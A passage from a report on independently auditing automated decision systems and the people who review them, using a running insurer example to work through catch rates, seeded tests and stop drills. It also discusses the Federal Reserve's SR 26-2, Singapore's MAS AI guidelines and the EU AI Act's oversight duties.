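In an independent audit, someone who did not build the system, run the review or choose the measurements asks many of the same questions as an incident investigator, but before any harm has occurred. The audit should assess the system and its oversight separately and give a verdict on each. In a combined score, an accurate system could make up for reviewers who catch almost nothing.

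### Auditing the system

The auditor first checks whether anyone validated the version now in use, and on what cases. The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 26-2 (April 2026), divides validation into three components: examining the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to check whether changes in products, clients or markets have made it less reliable. A sound model can still be risky if people misuse it, so the auditor should also compare how staff use the system day to day with the use that managers approved.

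For the comparison with outcomes, the auditor should recalculate the error rate from the raw records and break it down by type of case and level of confidence. At the insurer from the earlier sections, the overall error rate is 2%, but it is 14% among claims where the system's confidence is below 70%.

The auditor then picks several changes from the log, such as a vendor update or a new review threshold, and looks for the results of tests run before each one went live. Comparing the version numbers on saved outputs with the log can also reveal changes that nobody recorded. This kind of check could have found the trading limit that Citigroup loosened in 2020 and did not review until after the 2022 incident.

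Vendors often keep their code and training data secret, but the Federal Reserve expects banks to validate the models they buy. Deployers can do much of this validation by running the system on their own past cases. They should secure the right to audit when they sign the contract, because a vendor has little reason to grant it afterwards.

### Auditing the oversight

Suppose the insurer tells its auditor that handlers catch 60% of the errors in their queue and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, based on a year of seeded cases. The auditor draws 1,000 finished claims at random from the queue, and outside examiners decide them again using the blind method described earlier. The examiners find 65 system errors, 29 of which the handlers had caught. That is a catch rate of 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 57%, so the insurer's figure is probably too high. The handlers also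 overrode nine of the 935 correct decisions, which matches the claimed 1%.

The true catch rate may be even lower than 45%, because the count leaves out errors that both the handler and the examiner missed. If the examiners found only 80% of the errors that the handlers had missed, the true rate would be 29 out of 74, or 39%.

The auditor next looks at how the insurer made its seeded errors, who chose them, and whether anyone withdrew some after seeing the results. Suppose the insurer planted 500 errors, handlers caught 264, and managers then removed 60 of the missed ones as unfair. The catch rate would rise from 53% (264 of 500) to 60% (264 of 440). Some of the 60 may have been unfair, but the people who judge fairness should not know which errors the handlers missed. The remaining gap between 53% and 45% could be due to chance.

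Interviews can explain what the numbers cannot. The auditor should talk to each reviewer without a manager present and ask about particular occasions, such as the last time they objected to an output and what happened next. Sterz and colleagues describe several problems that such questions can bring out:

- Reviewers may have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that everyone ignores.
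- A reviewer may have two conflicting jobs, like a recruiter who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look best on paper.
- In a badly designed job, people may override outputs just to feel needed.

The auditor can check many of the answers against the logs. If a handler complains that a supervisor reverses most objections, the record of final decisions will show whether that is true.

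To test the stop procedure, the auditor arrives unannounced and asks whoever is on duty to stop a test copy of the system. The insurer's plan gives the duty manager 15 minutes to suspend all automated decisions and payments. The auditor times the suspension and checks that queued payments stop too. In a control room, the auditor should run the test on a simulator with whichever crew is on shift. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, told Singapore's regulator that "kill switches" may not be feasible for some designs. It listed alternatives such as slowing the system down, routing work to a fallback or disabling only part of it. If the deployer relies on one of these, the auditor should test it.

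Finally, the auditor works out the consequences of the gap between the claimed and measured catch rates. At 45%, handlers miss about 715 errors a year in their queue, compared with the 520 that managers had approved. Review is still worthwhile, because even the bottom of the measured range is well above this queue's break-even catch rate of about 18%. The insurer should keep its reviewers, correct its figure and ask the managers whether they still accept the risk. The blind sample takes about 5% as much time as the handlers spend on reviews in a year.

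### Evidence to request and grounds for failure

The first three rows below concern the system, and the others mainly concern its oversight.

| Evidence to request | Finding that should fail the audit |
|---|---|
| Validation report for the version in use | Nobody tested this version on the deployer's own cases |
| Raw outputs and later outcomes | The auditor cannot reproduce the reported error rate |
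| Change log with test results | A major change went live untested |
| Claimed catch rate and false override rate, with the data behind them | Either rate is missing, or the audit's own sample contradicts it |
| Every seeded case, including withdrawn ones | Someone removed missed seeds after seeing the results |
| Caseloads and time spent per case | Reviewers do not have time to read the material |
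| Permissions and drill records | Staff on duty cannot stop the system before the deadline |
| Findings of earlier audits | A serious finding is still open after its deadline |

By these standards, the insurer fails its oversight audit on two counts, the withdrawn seeds and the overstated catch rate, although its review does more good than harm. Without shutting anything down, the insurer could return to the earlier escalation plan and start at the step that matches the measured catch rate.

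A small audit is easy to pass because its confidence interval is wide. If the blind sample had contained only ten system errors and the handlers had caught four, the interval would have run from 17% to 69%, and the auditor could not have rejected the claim of 60%. The auditor should therefore fix the sample size and the pass mark before seeing any results, and the deployer should not be able to negotiate either down.

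### Effective challenge

SR 26-2 offers a useful test of an auditor's independence, which it calls "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to make others act on what they find.

Few people at the insurer would be qualified to do the audit alone. The head of quality runs the seeded tests, so cannot audit them. A data scientist from another department may be independent but unable to judge whether a claim should have been paid. An outside consultant may have both the knowledge and the independence but be unable to make the head of claims act. The insurer could pair the data scientist with an experienced claims handler from another office and have them report to the board's audit committee. It could check the auditors' influence by counting how many of their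 past findings led to a change.

Under the guidance, a bank's internal auditors judge whether the model validators' work is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies. They generally do not repeat the validation. The blind sample goes a little beyond that role, but an auditor who had read only the insurer's test reports might have accepted the figure of 60%.

An internal team can carry out an independent audit. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of a validation more important than the validators' place in the organisation. ASIFMA similarly asked Singapore's regulator to confirm that the "independent parties" who assess AI can be internal teams, provided they work separately from those who run it. ASIFMA's members have a financial interest in this, since they would have to pay for outside auditors, but the request is reasonable if the internal team does not report to the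 manager whose system it is checking.

SR 26-2 has four limits that matter here:

- It is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.
- The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, like the order router at Knight Capital.
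- It is mainly about models. A bank could follow all of it and still not know how many of a model's errors its loan officers catch.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the same guidance to national banks, mentions a planned request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's November framework for examiners, described earlier, has since addressed part of the gap. It covers reviewers' capacity and authority to halt a system.

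### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, so their scope is much wider than that of SR 26-2. Under the guidelines, institutions should apply and regularly review controls that include human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management.

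From 7 October 2027, institutions should have clear accountability at board level, an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risks. They should meet the expectations on human oversight by 7 October 2028, as Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports. This second phase also covers evaluation, third-party AI and having enough skilled staff.

Higher stakes call for stricter controls. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* lists credit decisions and insurance underwriting as uses that need closer scrutiny, while basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. An institution also remains accountable for AI it buys from a vendor. If it cannot bring the system's risk within its own limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the system.

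Under the draft that MAS published for consultation in November 2025, human oversight should allow for automation bias and decision fatigue, and include documented interventions and review processes, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* adds that overseers should have the necessary capabilities and authority, and that institutions should design their AI systems to make oversight easier.

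An auditor could test most of this. For example, the auditor could look for decision fatigue by comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift. A log of interventions is weaker evidence because it gives only an override rate.

The draft also asked for records detailed enough for an independent reviewer to understand how an institution developed its AI and, potentially, to replicate the results. ASIFMA objected that reproducing results is unrealistic, especially for models that keep changing, and proposed that auditors check methods instead. An institution can avoid part of this problem by saving each output when the system produces it. The auditor can then judge the decision the customer received, even if the model would now give a different answer.

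The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed in its draft guidelines that institutions with material exposure to AI risk set up dedicated cross-functional oversight. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA) argued that most firms already had suitable committees. The final guidelines allow institutions to rely on existing committees if those provide adequate oversight. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on AI agents.

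### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer. Article 14 is mainly about design, and requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers also have to identify measures that let the deployer oversee the system. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

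Article 26 sets out what deployers have to do. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, apply it to hospitals, which will have to:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data are representative, so far as the hospital controls them;
- monitor the system and keep its logs.

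Breaking the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. They recommend that hospitals validate each system on site, which would provide much of the evidence needed for the system audit.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) give the same new dates.

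| Example | Category | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that assesses a borrower's creditworthiness | Use listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Use listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that reads head scans as a medical device | Product under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The list of uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A system that only decides claims, like the one in this report's running example, may therefore fall outside the list, and its owner should get legal advice before assuming either way.

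Many older systems will be exempt from these duties for some time. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore keep using a 2027 scan reader for years without any duty under Article 26. Its patients would face the same risk of a missed haemorrhage as patients elsewhere, so the hospital has good reason to test its oversight before the law requires it.

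Deployers also cannot avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer. The European Commission states in draft guidelines that human involvement in a decision does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. It had not published the final version by 20 November 2026.

Banks also face pressure from financial supervisors. Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority (EBA) wants people to check AI results at several points in a long process, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Early checks can stop an error before later steps build on it. But as with the insurer's second handler, each extra check adds less protection than it appears to if the checkers share blind spots, so a bank should measure the share of errors caught at each point.

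### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

All these rules rely on people being able to oversee AI, and some researchers doubt that they can. Green (2022), discussed by Sterz and colleagues, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them. Critics fear that requiring human oversight will then legitimise flawed systems. A deployer can meet the requirement by hiring a reviewer, present every decision as a human one, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The 1.2-second reviews alleged at Cigna would be an example.

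Companies often buy AI because they hope it will make better decisions than their experts, but then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that this is a problem.

The AI Act only partly addresses the objection. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness, so a reviewer who cannot reduce the risk should not count as oversight. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate, and most of deployers' duties under Article 26 concern the reviewer's qualifications and working conditions. The 2026 amendment moved further away from requiring results, since deployers must still support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Another EBA official, Alain Otaegui, told journalists that banks need to keep "at least some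 minimum level of human on the loop", but a bank could meet that standard with a reviewer who catches no errors.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for human oversight: power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. These would rule out the worst sham oversight and help settle who is to blame. In their account, the first three make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per case and no file to read lacks the knowledge, so responsibility falls on whoever designed the job.

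However, the conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each is enough. An auditor visiting the insurer would find handlers with authority, training, 12 minutes per claim and a desire to do well. The handlers might meet all four conditions, but they would still miss more than half of the errors in their queue. The conditions help explain why a catch rate is low, but the auditor has to measure the rate first.

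Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. A deployer can apply this by running seeded tests before launch and assuming a catch rate of zero until it has the results. The legal scholar Johann Laux similarly argues for institutional checks on overseers, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. An independent audit is one such check, and a much stronger one than a committee that only reads the review team's own reports. At the insurer, such a committee would have seen a catch rate of 60%.

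Sterz and colleagues also cite research with more encouraging results, on systems designed to make human involvement useful. The AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system accepts the answer automatically if the set contains only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

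Regulators could require deployers to measure both the catch rate and the false override rate, have someone independent check the figures, and explain why the remaining errors are acceptable. If regulators only set a minimum catch rate, deployers could reach it by seeding easy errors or by using reviewers who object to almost everything. The best catch rate can also fall when a system improves, as the insurer's did, so a fixed minimum could push handlers to override more correct decisions.

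Some reasons for involving people would not show up in either rate. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people will weigh ethical considerations and judge unusual cases better than a machine. A family whose claim the insurer refused may also want a person to hear its side. These are good reasons, but a deployer that relies on them should state them openly and not assume, without a test, that the same person also protects against the system's errors.
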